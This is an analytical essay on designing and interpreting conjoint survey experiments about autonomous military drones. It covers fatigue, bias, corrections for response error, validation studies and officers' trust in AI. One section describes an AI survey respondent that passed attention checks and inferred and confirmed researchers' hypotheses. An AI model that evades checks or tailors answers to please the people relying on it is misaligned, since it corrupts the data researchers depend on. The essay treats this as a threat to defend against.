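The drone study shows each person ten drones with six attributes each, or 60 pieces of information. Someone who tires of reading may look only at the top row, or give every drone the same rating. Survey researchers call this "satisficing", which means doing just enough to get through the survey. It usually makes effects look smaller, because an attribute that people skip can't change their answers.

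Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the breaking point?*, tested how many attributes people can handle. Adding an attribute can change the effects of the others even when people aren't overloaded, because it replaces something they had been guessing. So the researchers first searched for "filler" attributes that people couldn't guess from the main ones. For example, knowing a Senate candidate's view on same-sex marriage doesn't help people guess which 19th-century president the candidate is related to. The researchers then randomly varied the number of fillers. Respondents were 20 points more likely to choose a candidate from their own party when there were no fillers, and this effect never fell below 15 points with up to 35 fillers.

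Fillers that people care about shrank the measured effects more. In a second experiment, about hotel rooms, an ocean view made people 17.5 points more likely to choose a room when the table had no fillers. The effect was 14 points with six fillers, such as the pillow material, and 8 points with 18. The other large effects also shrank, so the ranking of the attributes stayed the same. Part of the shrinkage would happen even if everybody read every row, since a better pillow can make up for a worse view.

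A seventh attribute would therefore do little harm to the drone study. But comparing effects across studies with very different numbers of attributes is risky, because autonomy could lower support by 12 points in a table with six rows and by 8 points in a table with 20, even among people with identical opinions.

Extra rounds seem to do even less harm. In a companion study, the same researchers asked people to choose between presidential candidates 30 times. The effect of a candidate's party was 26 points in the first round, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth.

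Many of these respondents take surveys regularly for pay and were judging familiar things, whereas few people have compared two military drones. Researchers should therefore look for signs of fatigue, such as very fast answers or smaller effects in later rounds. An attention check also helps, as long as it comes before respondents see the first drone. If it comes later, an upsetting scenario could affect who passes, and dropping those who fail could leave groups that are no longer comparable.

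Identical ratings are harder to interpret. A person who strongly disapproves of all ten drones may have stopped reading or may oppose every military drone. Dropping these people would remove some of the strongest opponents and make the public look more favorable to the drones than it is. It seems better to keep them and report the results with and without the fastest respondents.

People may also read the first row most carefully or remember the last one best. Shuffling the rows, as recommended earlier, averages over these differences but doesn't remove them. Suppose autonomy lowers support by 16 points when it is in the top row and by 8 when it is in the bottom row. The researcher can estimate the effect separately for each position, as well as the average. If the estimates differ a lot, the average mostly reflects how people read the table, and the researcher should report the range.

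### Embarrassment and guesses about the study

Some respondents may worry that approving of a drone that kills without permission makes them look callous. Others, perhaps soldiers, may worry about looking squeamish if they disapprove. Researchers call the resulting misreporting social desirability bias. A conjoint table may reduce it by giving respondents another reason to cite for their choice, such as the autonomous drone's lower civilian death toll.

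Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2021), in *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, tested this in two studies, one about environmental conservation and one about congressional candidates. Some respondents saw ordinary pairs in which every attribute could differ. Others saw pairs that differed only in the sensitive attribute, so their choice revealed what they thought of it. People also pay more attention to an attribute when nothing else differs, so the researchers added a control condition to remove that influence. They estimated that the ordinary design reduced the bias by about two-thirds of the size of the AMCE, which would be about 8 points if the AMCE were 12. They describe the results as exploratory, and the estimates changed somewhat with the statistical model.

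Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Social desirability bias in candidate conjoint experiments*, Dahl randomly assigned 7,059 respondents to designs that made it easier or harder to hide socially undesirable preferences. The designs affected how aware people were of the sensitive features, but in one version of the paper Dahl found no detectable effect on respondents' priorities.

To count how many people prefer human control, a researcher has to offer them two drones that differ only in who decides, so people who choose the autonomous drone cannot attribute their choice to another feature. An anonymous online survey helps, and so does adding pairs that differ in several ways. If people favor human control much more strongly when nothing else differs, they may be embarrassed to choose the autonomous drone, or they may be paying more attention to who decides.

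Respondents may also try to please the researcher. Someone who reads "nobody can stop it after launch" could guess that the study is about killer robots and that the researcher expects disapproval. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) tested for this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* by telling some respondents the hypothesis. In experiments with more than 12,000 people, this generally didn't move answers toward the hypothesis, and even paying people to confirm it didn't do so consistently, so the problem is probably small in online surveys. To check, a researcher could tell a random tenth of the sample that the researchers expect people to object to drones without an operator, then see whether their answers differ from everyone else's.

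### Random errors in forced choices

Even attentive people sometimes contradict themselves. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published conjoint studies with new respondents. After five choices, they showed each person the first pair again with the left and right columns swapped. Even after the researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check, people picked the same profile only 73% to 81% of the time, depending on the study, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. None of the 9,472 people surveyed reported noticing a repeated question.

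Intra-respondent reliability is the share of repeated answers that agree. It is higher for simpler questions. Clayton and colleagues repeated a separate survey after about a week and found that reliability was 80% for choices between candidates and 87% to 97% for ordinary questions about party and policy.

To see what these errors do to an AMCE, suppose that each person prefers one of the two drones but picks the other by mistake with probability q. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are mistaken, so the reliability r is

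> r = (1 − q)² + q²

If a share p of people truly prefer a drone, the share who pick it is

> p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q = q + (1 − 2q) × p

The AMCE is the difference between two such shares. The q at the start is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

> observed AMCE = (1 − 2q) × true AMCE

Random mistakes therefore pull the AMCE toward zero. To undo this, we need 1 − 2q, which follows from the reliability:

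> 1 − 2q = √(2r − 1)

With a reliability of 0.75, 1 − 2q is √0.5, or about 0.71, so q is about 0.15. If the observed effect of autonomy is −0.10, the corrected effect is −0.10/0.71, or about −0.14. With the reliability of 0.87 that Lushenko found among military officers, the corrected effect would be about −0.12.

Correcting for response error moves marginal means away from 50%. If people pick autonomous drones 45% of the time, the corrected figure is (0.45 − 0.145)/0.71, or about 43%.

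The correction enlarges the margin of error at least as much as the estimate, so it doesn't make weak evidence strong. Mistakes also increase the number of answers a study needs. At a reliability of 0.75, a true effect of 10 points shows up as 7, and detecting 7 points takes twice as many answers as detecting 10.

Response errors can make a difference between groups look smaller or larger than it is, or reverse its sign. Suppose autonomy lowers support by 20 points among both older and younger people, but reliability is 80% for the older group and 70% for the younger one. The observed effects would be −15.5 and −12.6, so older people would seem to care more about autonomy when they only answer more consistently. Clayton and colleagues often found lower reliability among younger, male and non-white respondents, and they recommend estimating it separately for each group. Across 1,870 group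 differences in the eight studies, this correction enlarged 82%, shrank 12% and reversed the sign of 5%. It nearly eliminated a 4-point difference between men and women in attitudes to immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorization.

All of this requires one extra question. R-universe's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias* documents software that makes the correction from a single repeated task. For older data without a repeated task, Clayton and colleagues estimate reliability by comparing pairs of tasks that differ in many attributes with pairs that differ in few, then extrapolating to pairs that don't differ at all. In the eight studies, these estimates came close to the reliability they measured directly.

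### When the correction fails

The formula is for choices between two options. Clayton and colleagues caution that ratings, rankings and choices among three or more profiles need their own methods. On a rating scale, mistakes that average out to zero make the estimate less precise but don't shrink it. But mistakes may not average out, because someone who means to answer "strongly disapprove" can only err toward approval. Mistakes at the ends of the scale therefore push average ratings toward the middle. The drone study's main question is a rating, so the researcher shouldn't divide its AMCE by 0.71. Repeating the first pair is still worthwhile because it shows how consistent the ratings are and lets the researcher correct the forced choices.

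The mistakes also have to be unrelated to what people prefer. If some respondents hide their approval of autonomous drones because it embarrasses them, their answers are wrong in one direction only. If this accounts for 3 points of an observed effect of −10, dividing by 0.71 enlarges those 3 points along with the rest.

The formula also works poorly if a few people make most of the mistakes. Clayton and colleagues found little sign that reliability depends on which profiles people see, but it does depend on the person. In an extreme case, half of the respondents toss a coin every time and the other half never make a mistake. Reliability is again 75%, since the first half agree with themselves 50% of the time and the second half always do. But the coin-tossers contribute no effect, so an observed −0.10 means −0.20 among the people who were paying attention, while the formula gives −0.14. Real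 samples are probably somewhere between this case and one in which everyone makes mistakes equally often, so the corrected estimate may still be too small.

Finally, respondents can answer consistently without thinking carefully. A respondent who looks only at the row about civilian deaths will give the same answer twice whenever the drones differ in that row.

### Answers written by AI

Members of online panels earn money for completing surveys, which gives them a reason to let an AI do it. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. It kept a consistent identity throughout a survey, and it could work out what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it. Westwood didn't measure how many existing answers come from AI. But models have improved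 a lot since then, so attention checks now offer little protection against someone who uses a good model.

A small share of such answers could distort a study of autonomy if the AI consistently favors one version of the scenario. In the earlier example, 60% of people approve of the strike with a human in control and 40% approve without one. If a tenth of the answers came from an AI that always approves of the human-controlled strike and always rejects the autonomous one, approval would become 64% and 36%, and the effect of autonomy would grow from −20 to −28 points.

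Repeating a question won't expose AI-generated answers. If AI accounts for 10% of respondents and always answers consistently, while people do so 75% of the time, measured reliability rises from 75% to 77.5%.

A panel member who uses a chatbot to answer the survey may also introduce errors like those of the simulated respondents described earlier. Unlike in a deliberate simulation, the researcher doesn't know which answers came from a model and so can't remove them.

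The best defense is probably to control who gets the survey. A researcher can draw a random sample of people and contact them by phone or mail instead of inviting anyone who wants the payment. This makes it much harder for one person to submit hundreds of answers, but it costs more and doesn't stop respondents from asking a chatbot for help.

### Hypothetical answers and real behavior

Approving of an imaginary drone has no consequences, so people may answer differently from how they would act. The best test of whether they do uses the Swiss citizenship votes mentioned earlier. Until 2003, some municipalities let voters decide by secret ballot whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's origin, education, language skills and other attributes. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*,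 Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked 1,979 Swiss citizens to judge imaginary applicants with the same attributes, then compared how the attributes affected survey answers and real votes. They also ran one of their survey designs on students and staff at a university in Zurich.

| Design | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, two applicants | 2 | 9 | 56% |
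| Vignettes, two applicants | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Table, two applicants, forced choice | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| Vignette, one applicant | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Table, one applicant | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Table, two applicants, forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 points more likely to fail than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table with two applicants reproduced this penalty almost exactly. The single vignette showed no clear penalty, even though it looked most like the real leaflets. This may be because people who judged one applicant at a time were more likely to accept everyone (last column), which hides the effect of every attribute. The penalty also did not appear in the university sample, so a drone study that relies on students could be badly wrong about the public.

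Even the best design overestimated overall support. It predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, but they rejected 37%. If the same is true of weapons, a survey's estimate of how much autonomy lowers approval is more reliable than its estimate of how many people approve, which is the figure newspapers usually report.

According to *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026), a treatment may have different effects with real and imaginary stakes even when the average answers are similar. Researchers therefore have to check average answers and treatment effects separately.

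Stated answers have predicted behavior less well in other comparisons. For *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) asked 1,000 Hungarians in 2022 how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data under various conditions. Nine months later, they invited the same people to do it. Of the 769 who were still on the panel and had the necessary accounts, 62% consented but only 21% donated their data. Stated willingness was only moderately correlated with donating (0.28). Attitudes mattered more for stated willingness, while demographic traits mattered more for donating. Some of the gap may be due to the effort of donating, which included downloading and uploading files and completing a long questionnaire.

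For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 applications to German employers with job openings and recorded the responses. Eight weeks later they showed the same employers very similar applicants in a survey. The survey results didn't match the employers' behavior well. Pickett (2025) objected that the two experiments weren't similar enough to compare, because they differed in some attribute levels, the applicants' names and photos, and the setting. Forster and Neugebauer (2025) replied in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that the mismatch remained after they filtered out respondents who gave socially desirable answers or made little effort. They also argued that a survey can hardly ever reproduce the features of a real decision exactly. This answers Pickett only in part, because if surveys can hardly ever match the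 real decision, the mismatch could come from the differences in design and not from people misreporting what they would do.

Möller and Petzold reviewed 16 such validation studies in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* They found that when the behavior requires little sacrifice or social norms about it are weak, vignettes often identify what influences people, though they exaggerate how many will act. Vignettes do much worse when the behavior requires substantial sacrifice and the norms are strong, as with discrimination in hiring. Opinions about military drones don't fit neatly into either group, because norms about killing are strong but approving of a drone requires no sacrifice from a citizen, in a survey or outside it.

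People may also weigh information differently when something is at stake. In a laboratory experiment in *External validity of inferred attribute non‐attendance* (2026), participants with imaginary payoffs seemed to ignore two of the four attributes, while participants with real payoffs showed no sign of ignoring any. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (Fu and Li, 2024) uses a formal model to show how attention and salience can make the effects in a conjoint experiment differ from those in real life. For instance, a table gives every attribute one row, but news coverage of a real strike might focus on the victims and leave out who approved the attack.

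### A benchmark for AI autonomy

The Swiss comparison worked because voters made thousands of real decisions and the researchers knew what information the leaflets had given voters. Citizens don't vote on individual drone strikes, and an election result mixes opinions about weapons with opinions about other issues. Soldiers make real decisions about AI, such as whether to override it. But a soldier may leave a system alone because of orders or a heavy workload, so this behavior wouldn't show what the public thinks.

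Alternatively, the researcher could give respondents a $2 bonus after they read about a strike and let them donate some of it to a group that campaigns to ban autonomous weapons. If those who read that no operator could stop the drone gave more than the others, that would show they object enough to give up at least a little money. The measure would be rough, since someone might dislike this particular strike but oppose a ban.

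Civilian uses allow a closer match. Suppose respondents write a short essay for a chance to win $50 and choose whether a person or an AI will judge it. The researcher randomly varies the stated error rate of each judge, then uses the judge each respondent chose. Another random group answers the same question hypothetically. Comparing the groups would show whether real stakes change how many people choose the AI and how much its error rate affects that choice. The results might not carry over to weapons, where a mistake can kill someone rather than lose them a prize.

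For weapons, it may be more useful to test whether people's opinions last. Most citizens never do more about autonomous weapons than express an opinion, but governments may still respond to those opinions. A researcher could survey the same people before and after a widely reported strike by an autonomous weapon, and check whether their answers to the scenarios predicted whose approval fell. If opinions change as soon as a real strike is in the news, a government that relied on the earlier survey would misjudge the public's reaction.

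## Testing for objections that better results do not remove

A person who opposes autonomous drones because they kill too many civilians has a conditional objection, which good enough results would remove, while a person who thinks a machine should never decide to kill has a categorical objection, which no improvement in results would remove. *Algorithmic Aversion?* calls these concerns contingent and non-contingent, and *Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025), a study of 940 occupations, calls them performance-based and principle-based. If most opposition is conditional, it may fade as the technology improves, but if it is categorical, a government that waits for better drones will face the same opponents later.

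A person can dislike autonomy itself without objecting to it categorically. Someone may prefer a human-operated drone to an autonomous one that performs equally well, yet accept the autonomous one if it would save ten lives. This objection is conditional because good enough results outweigh it. So if autonomy still has an effect when researchers hold errors and deaths equal, that effect could come entirely from people with conditional objections.

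### Two populations with the same average

In two hypothetical countries, everyone approves of 60% of the human-controlled drones they read about, depending on the mission and other details. In the divided country, a fifth of the people never approve of an autonomous drone, and the rest don't care whether a human is in control. In the uniform country, everyone is slightly less willing to accept an autonomous drone than a human-controlled one.

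| | Human-controlled | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Divided country: one fifth of people | 60% | 0% |
| Divided country: everyone else | 60% | 60% |
| Divided country: average | 60% | 48% |
| Uniform country: everyone | 60% | 48% |

The AMCE of autonomy is the same in both:

> Divided country: 0.2 × (0 − 60) + 0.8 × (60 − 60) = −12 points
>
> Uniform country: 48 − 60 = −12 points

The marginal means are the same too, and a larger sample would only estimate the same numbers more precisely. But in the divided country, at most 80% of people would ever accept a better drone, whereas nobody in the uniform country rules it out. To tell the two countries apart, researchers need either scenarios in which autonomy performs extremely well or several answers from each person.

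### Widening the performance gap

One test is to increase the autonomous drone's advantage over the human-controlled one in steps and see where support stops rising. The human-controlled drone might pick the wrong target 10% of the time, and the autonomous one 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1%. The share of people who prefer the autonomous drone would level off at 80% in the divided country but could approach 100% in the uniform one. In the Boko Haram experiment, support rose only from 62% to 67% when the autonomous drone's advantage went from modest to large, which may be a leveling-off of this kind.

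But support can also level off because people stop believing the numbers as they become more impressive. Someone who expects autonomous drones to hit the wrong target half the time may read "0.1%" and assume the real rate is 20%. A researcher can ask respondents what error rate they expect after reading the scenario, but simply dropping those who give a higher rate than the one stated could remove many of the categorical objectors the test is meant to find. People who hate the idea of autonomous weapons may be especially quick to doubt good news about them.

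Careless answers can also look like refusals. If people pick the wrong drone by mistake 15% of the time, support levels off at 85% even when everyone prefers the autonomous drone. In the divided country, support would level off at 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 71%, and a researcher who ignored mistakes would conclude that 29% of people object categorically, when only 20% do.

The test also covers only the results that the researcher chose to improve. A person who fears that an enemy could hack the drone will still object even if it rarely picks the wrong target. That objection is conditional, but it will look categorical until a scenario addresses hacking.

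### Counting people who always refuse

A more direct approach is to show each person several autonomous drones and count the people who reject them all. If everyone rates five, about 21% of people in the divided country will do so. These are the fifth who always refuse, plus a few others who happened to see five drones they disliked. In the uniform country, about 4% (0.52⁵) will reject all five. With only two autonomous drones per person, the figures are 33% and 27%, which are much harder to tell apart. The drone study designed earlier shows each person ten drones, but on average only two or three are fully autonomous, so it would need to show each person more autonomous drones.

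The count should include only people who approve of at least one human-controlled drone, which leaves out those who oppose every military drone.

Even a long series of refusals doesn't prove that a person would never accept an autonomous drone. Someone who would accept one in ten has a 59% chance of rejecting five in a row, and that chance drops below 5% only at 29 refusals. Counting refusals can also miss categorical objectors. One who clicks the wrong answer one time in ten has a 41% chance of approving at least one of the five drones by accident.

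Rudolph, Freitag and Thurner (2023), in *Deontological and consequentialist preferences towards arms exports*, used this approach to find people who reject the arms trade on principle. From October 2020 to January 2021, they surveyed 3,250 people in Germany and 3,367 in France. Respondents saw six pairs of possible arms deals with unnamed countries, chose one deal from each pair and rated all twelve on a seven-point scale. The deals had nine attributes, including the buyer's human rights record, whether it was at war, and the money and jobs at stake. The equipment ranged from protective gear to tanks and aircraft, but didn't include autonomous weapons.

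The researchers first looked at the most favorable deals, such as defensive equipment for a peaceful democracy that respected human rights and was a close trade and security partner. About 15% of respondents were strictly opposed even to these. Random draws rarely produce such favorable deals, so this figure comes from fewer than 100 of about 79,000 ratings and has a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points. A researcher who wants to know how people react to the best case should show it to every respondent instead of relying on random draws.

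Rudolph and colleagues partly did so with a separate short scenario. One version described a lucrative sale to a democracy that respected human rights, and respondents had to explain their answer in at least two sentences. Of the 1,654 people who read this version, 247 rejected the sale and had also rated all twelve earlier deals below the middle of the scale. Their explanations show why refusals alone aren't enough: 188 gave a reason of principle, 30 objected to the consequences, and the other 29 wrote something unclear or illegible. The estimate therefore depends on how strictly one defines a refusal:

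| Definition of a categorical objector | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Rated every deal below the middle of the scale and rejected the favorable sale | 15% |
| The same, and gave a reason of principle | 11% |
| The same, but gave every deal the lowest possible rating | About 7% |

Rudolph and colleagues settle on an estimate of 10–15% overall, with 14–16% in Germany and 7–10% in France. They acknowledge that some refusers may have had a condition the scenarios didn't meet, or may by chance have seen no deal they would accept.

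A forced choice wouldn't have identified the people who objected on principle. When they had to pick a deal, they still tended to avoid buyers with bad human rights records, though less consistently than other respondents did. Money and strategic interests hardly affected their choices.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 provided an unplanned test. Polls had found that about two-thirds of Germans opposed sending weapons to Ukraine, but after the invasion about two-thirds approved, so much of the earlier opposition was evidently conditional. The third who remained opposed is large enough to include the 14–16% whom the experiment had classified as categorical objectors, but only interviewing those people again could have shown whether they still objected.

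### Examining one combination at a time

An AMCE of −12 could also be the average of two different effects. If drones often pick the wrong target in half the scenarios and rarely do in the other half, autonomy could lower approval by 24 points in the first half and by nothing in the second. The objection would then disappear when the drone performs well. Another test is to estimate the effect of autonomy separately for each combination of the other attributes. An effect that persists in the best combination is at least consistent with a categorical objection.

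Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, collected data that allow this comparison for types of weapon. In January 2023, they asked 1,046 Americans about US strikes on a munitions factory during a conflict between Japan and two adversaries, China and Russia. The strikes varied in four ways:

- the weapon (cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear);
- the chance of destroying the factory (65% or 95%);
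- the number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people);
- the country attacked (China or Russia).

Respondents rated twenty strikes on a five-point scale, from strong disapproval to strong approval, and chose one from each of ten pairs. Autonomous weapons weren't among the options, and the researchers suggest studying them in future work.

Using a nuclear weapon instead of a conventional one lowered the average rating by 0.91 points. Killing "a massive amount of" people instead of "some" lowered it by 0.57, and a 95% chance of success instead of 65% raised it by 0.18. The article concludes that casualties influenced support most, and 71% of respondents said casualties were very important to them, compared with 58% for the type of weapon. But switching from conventional to nuclear weapons changed the ratings more than going from the lowest to the highest casualties.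 As with autonomy and deaths, this ranking depends on which levels the researchers included.

The combinations are more informative. The following ratings, calculated from the article's regression results, are for strikes on Russia with a 65% chance of success:

| | Kills "some" people | Kills "a massive amount of" people |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional weapon | 2.90 | 2.18 |
| Nuclear weapon | 1.78 | 1.48 |

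People rated a nuclear strike that killed "some" people lower than a conventional strike that killed "a massive amount". Raising the nuclear strike's chance of success to 95% brings its rating to about 1.96, still below the worst conventional strike. When respondents had to choose, they picked a non-nuclear strike with a moderate chance of success over a nuclear one with a high chance 76% of the time.

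This looks like an objection that better results don't remove, but there are other explanations. Because "some" doesn't specify a number, a respondent might imagine thirty deaths from a conventional bomb and thirty thousand from a nuclear one, in which case the two strikes in the left-hand column don't have equal casualties. Allison and colleagues chose vague amounts partly because exact counts are rarely known in advance and partly because precise numbers can numb people. That is reasonable for a study of how the public reacts to news, but it makes it harder to rule out that respondents were objecting to the deaths they expected.

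Respondents may also have feared retaliation. When asked, they thought a significant Chinese counterattack was about equally likely after a conventional strike (87.1%) and a chemical one (87.6%), even though they liked chemical weapons much less. But the question covered only how likely retaliation was. A person could expect a counterattack after any of these strikes and still fear a much worse one after a nuclear strike.

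The averages also don't show how many people always refuse nuclear weapons. The article says that people rely on "categorical heuristics", or quick judgments based on a weapon's category. Someone can make such a judgment and still accept the weapon sometimes. In the 76% comparison, people chose the nuclear strike 24% of the time, though a forced choice doesn't show whether they approved of it.

Categorical objections should also show up in the interaction between autonomy and performance. In the divided country, a fifth of people reject autonomous drones however well they perform, so an improvement that raises approval of human-controlled drones by 20 points will raise approval of autonomous ones by only 16. Allison and colleagues found a similar pattern. A higher chance of success raised the rating of a conventional strike by 0.27 and that of a nuclear strike by about 0.15. But ratings of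 nuclear strikes were low to begin with, and the margin of error is wide enough that the true difference could be close to zero. Detecting a 4-point difference in the drone study would take about 19,600 answers, even with only two levels each of autonomy and performance.

Analyzing individual profiles takes even more data. With 14,112 answers spread over 240 profiles, the drone study would have about 59 answers per profile and a margin of error of 13 points for each. The researcher should name one best case in the preregistered plan instead of searching all 240.

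The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, however useful the attacks would be. Dill and Schubiger, in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* (2021), tested whether Americans' preferences agree with that rule and others. In August 2017, they asked 3,000 people to imagine a US invasion of a fictional country called Esor. Each respondent read either that terrorists there were about to attack the United States, that the terrorists posed no threat, or nothing about a threat. Each then judged five pairs of air attacks and five pairs of strategies for the whole war, choosing one from each pair and rating both.

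For the attacks, the main effects on people's choices were:

| Change in the attack | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Target is a military commander instead of a civilian official | +8 points |
| Contribution to victory is very high instead of low | +20 points |
| About 2,000 civilians die instead of two at most | −31 points |

On average, people preferred the target that the law allows, but military benefit and civilian deaths changed their choices more. These averages don't show whether anyone treats the legal rule as absolute. The 8 points could come from a minority who never accept a civilian target or from a mild preference that everyone shares, as could the −12 in the two imaginary countries. Dill and Schubiger note that their averages may hide important differences between people.

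The reason for the war had little influence on these trade-offs. Reading about an imminent threat raised support for the invasion by about 15 points on a 100-point scale compared with reading nothing about a threat, but it barely changed how much weight people gave to the target or to civilian deaths. When people chose between strategies, American casualties had the largest effect. Losing 200,000 US troops instead of 200 lowered the chance of choosing a strategy by 33 percentage points, while three million foreign civilian deaths instead of 3,000 lowered it by about 20.

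This experiment didn't include autonomous weapons either. All three conjoint studies are useful models for a study of autonomy, but we can't use them to estimate how many people would refuse an autonomous weapon however good its results were.

### Measuring moral conviction

Researchers can also ask people whether their opinion is a moral conviction, which Skitka (2021) defines as an attitude that people perceive as grounded in a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. A survey might ask, "How closely is your opinion of autonomous weapons connected to your beliefs about right and wrong?" Jungherr and colleagues' nine-country survey uses a related measure, a scale of principled opposition.

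Moral objections are common. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites a 2020 Ipsos survey in which 66% of people who opposed autonomous weapons thought that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line". But 53% said that the weapons would be unaccountable, so at least 19% gave both reasons. When people have several reasons, it is hard to know whether the moral one alone would keep them opposed.

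A moral conviction can also be about results. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, therefore ask two things about attitudes to autonomous weapons: whether people hold them with moral conviction, and whether people care about the weapons' inherent characteristics or about outcomes. Together these give four kinds of reasoning, which one could illustrate like this:

| | Concerned with outcomes | Concerned with inherent characteristics |
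|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | "It's wrong because it will kill more civilians." | "It's wrong for a machine to decide to kill." |
| No moral conviction | "It probably won't hit the target." | "I don't like machines acting on their own." |

The person in the top left may feel as strongly as the one in the top right, but might support an autonomous weapon that protected civilians better than soldiers do. A researcher who counted everyone with a moral conviction as a categorical objector would misclassify this person.

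Horowitz and Maxey tested their framework in two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of Americans. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had different kinds of reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. *Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, built its categories from morality and effectiveness instead. The change makes sense because protecting civilians is an outcome people can care about for moral reasons, and "effectiveness" doesn't capture it well.

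Researchers can also ask opponents directly whether better results would change their minds. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* did this for four civilian uses of AI. Most participants didn't oppose the uses, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. However, respondents give up nothing by saying this, and they may be bad at predicting how they would react to a benefit they have never seen.

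The wording probably also matters a great deal. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), participants decided whether AI applications should exist and then said what would change their decision. About 53% of the answers mentioned how well the AI works and 42% its effects on society, while almost nobody said that nothing would. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because this one covered different applications and its answers came from supporters as well as opponents. Still, asking "What would change your mind?" encourages people to think of a condition, while asking "Would you still be opposed?" encourages them to stand firm. A careful survey would put each question to a random half of the sample.

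Finally, a categorical moral objection may be to AI in general rather than to autonomy. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that a single underlying factor best explained attitudes to all four uses, so people who objected to one on moral grounds tended to object to the others. Some of them might also reject a drone whose software only suggests targets to an operator.

### Adding these tests to the drone study

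The drone study could easily combine the tests. After rating the ten random drones, everyone would rate the same two additional drones. In one case, an operator approves the attack, but the drone has a 70% chance of success, picks the wrong target 10% of the time and will probably kill five civilians. In the other, nobody can stop the drone after launch, but it has a 90% chance of success, picks the wrong target 1% of the time and will probably kill no civilians. People who reject the autonomous drone would then say why, what error rate they actually expect from it, and what, if anything, would change their minds.

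The researcher could report two figures. The higher one would include everyone who approved of at least one human-controlled drone but no autonomous one. The lower one would include only those who also believed the stated performance and gave a reason unrelated to results. If the figures were 18% and 9%, up to half of the apparent refusers might accept an autonomous drone they trusted. A ministry could interview that group again a year later, with a longer record of good performance to show them. Some people counted in the lower figure might change their minds too, since a person who sincerely says "never" may not have imagined every case.

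## Results for military AI

Lushenko's survey of US military officers is the experiment closest to the drone study designed earlier. It randomly varied nine features of an AI technology, including its autonomy. Experiments with the general public have varied fewer features. Several describe only autonomous weapons, so they can show what makes such weapons more acceptable but not how much autonomy itself matters.

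### Officers' trust in AI

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed senior officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Nearly one hundred officers gave more than 800 usable ratings, according to *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's shorter account of the survey for the Modern War Institute.

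The scenarios varied the AI's platform (ground, air or space), purpose, precision, autonomy, contribution to the mission and regulation. They also varied the number of civilian casualties, the number of soldiers saved and which other country used the technology. Autonomy had three levels: manual operation, mixed control (which keeps some human control) and full autonomy. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated these effects, among others:

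| Change in the scenario | Effect on average trust |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy instead of mixed control | −0.09 |
| Highest number of civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

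Lushenko describes such effects as changes in the probability of trust, but the officers rated their trust on a five-point scale. An effect of −0.09 is a drop of about a third of a point on that original scale.

Civilian casualties mattered most, but as in any conjoint experiment, that ranking depends on the levels chosen for each attribute. Casualties ranged from almost none to the study's worst case, while the effect for mission contribution covers only the change from medium to high.

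Average trust was 0.68 under mixed control and 0.59 under full autonomy, so even full autonomy scored slightly above the middle of the scale. Of the averages Lushenko discusses, only the one for the highest casualties (0.47) was below the middle. Maximum precision raised trust by about as much as full autonomy lowered it, and some officers seemed to weigh the two against each other. One wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which sounds like a categorical objection, though this officer also accepted that AI would be a big part of the future. The averages can't show how many officers share either view.

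Officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under mixed control, though more than fully autonomous AI. If their only objection had been to giving a machine authority, they should have trusted manually operated AI most. Perhaps they thought that a person and a machine perform better together, or were unsure what a manually operated AI would contribute. A study that compared only manual operation with full autonomy would have found a smaller effect than −0.09.

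### Fully autonomous strikes

Trust was particularly low when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. Lushenko reports a coefficient of −0.12 for this combination and calls it an interaction effect. How much worse autonomy is in strikes than elsewhere depends on what that number measures. The article names four purposes: strikes, intelligence collection, communications relay and protection. If these were equally common, an average effect of −0.09 leaves two possibilities:

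| What −0.12 measures | Effect of full autonomy in strikes | Effect in other uses |
|---|---|---|
| The whole effect of full autonomy in strikes | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| The extra effect in strikes, compared with other uses | −0.18 | −0.06 |

The upper row seems more likely. The study's reference levels are strikes and mixed control, so in a regression with interactions, the coefficient for full autonomy would normally give its effect in strikes, compared with mixed control. If the upper row is right, officers minded autonomy in strikes only moderately more than in other uses.

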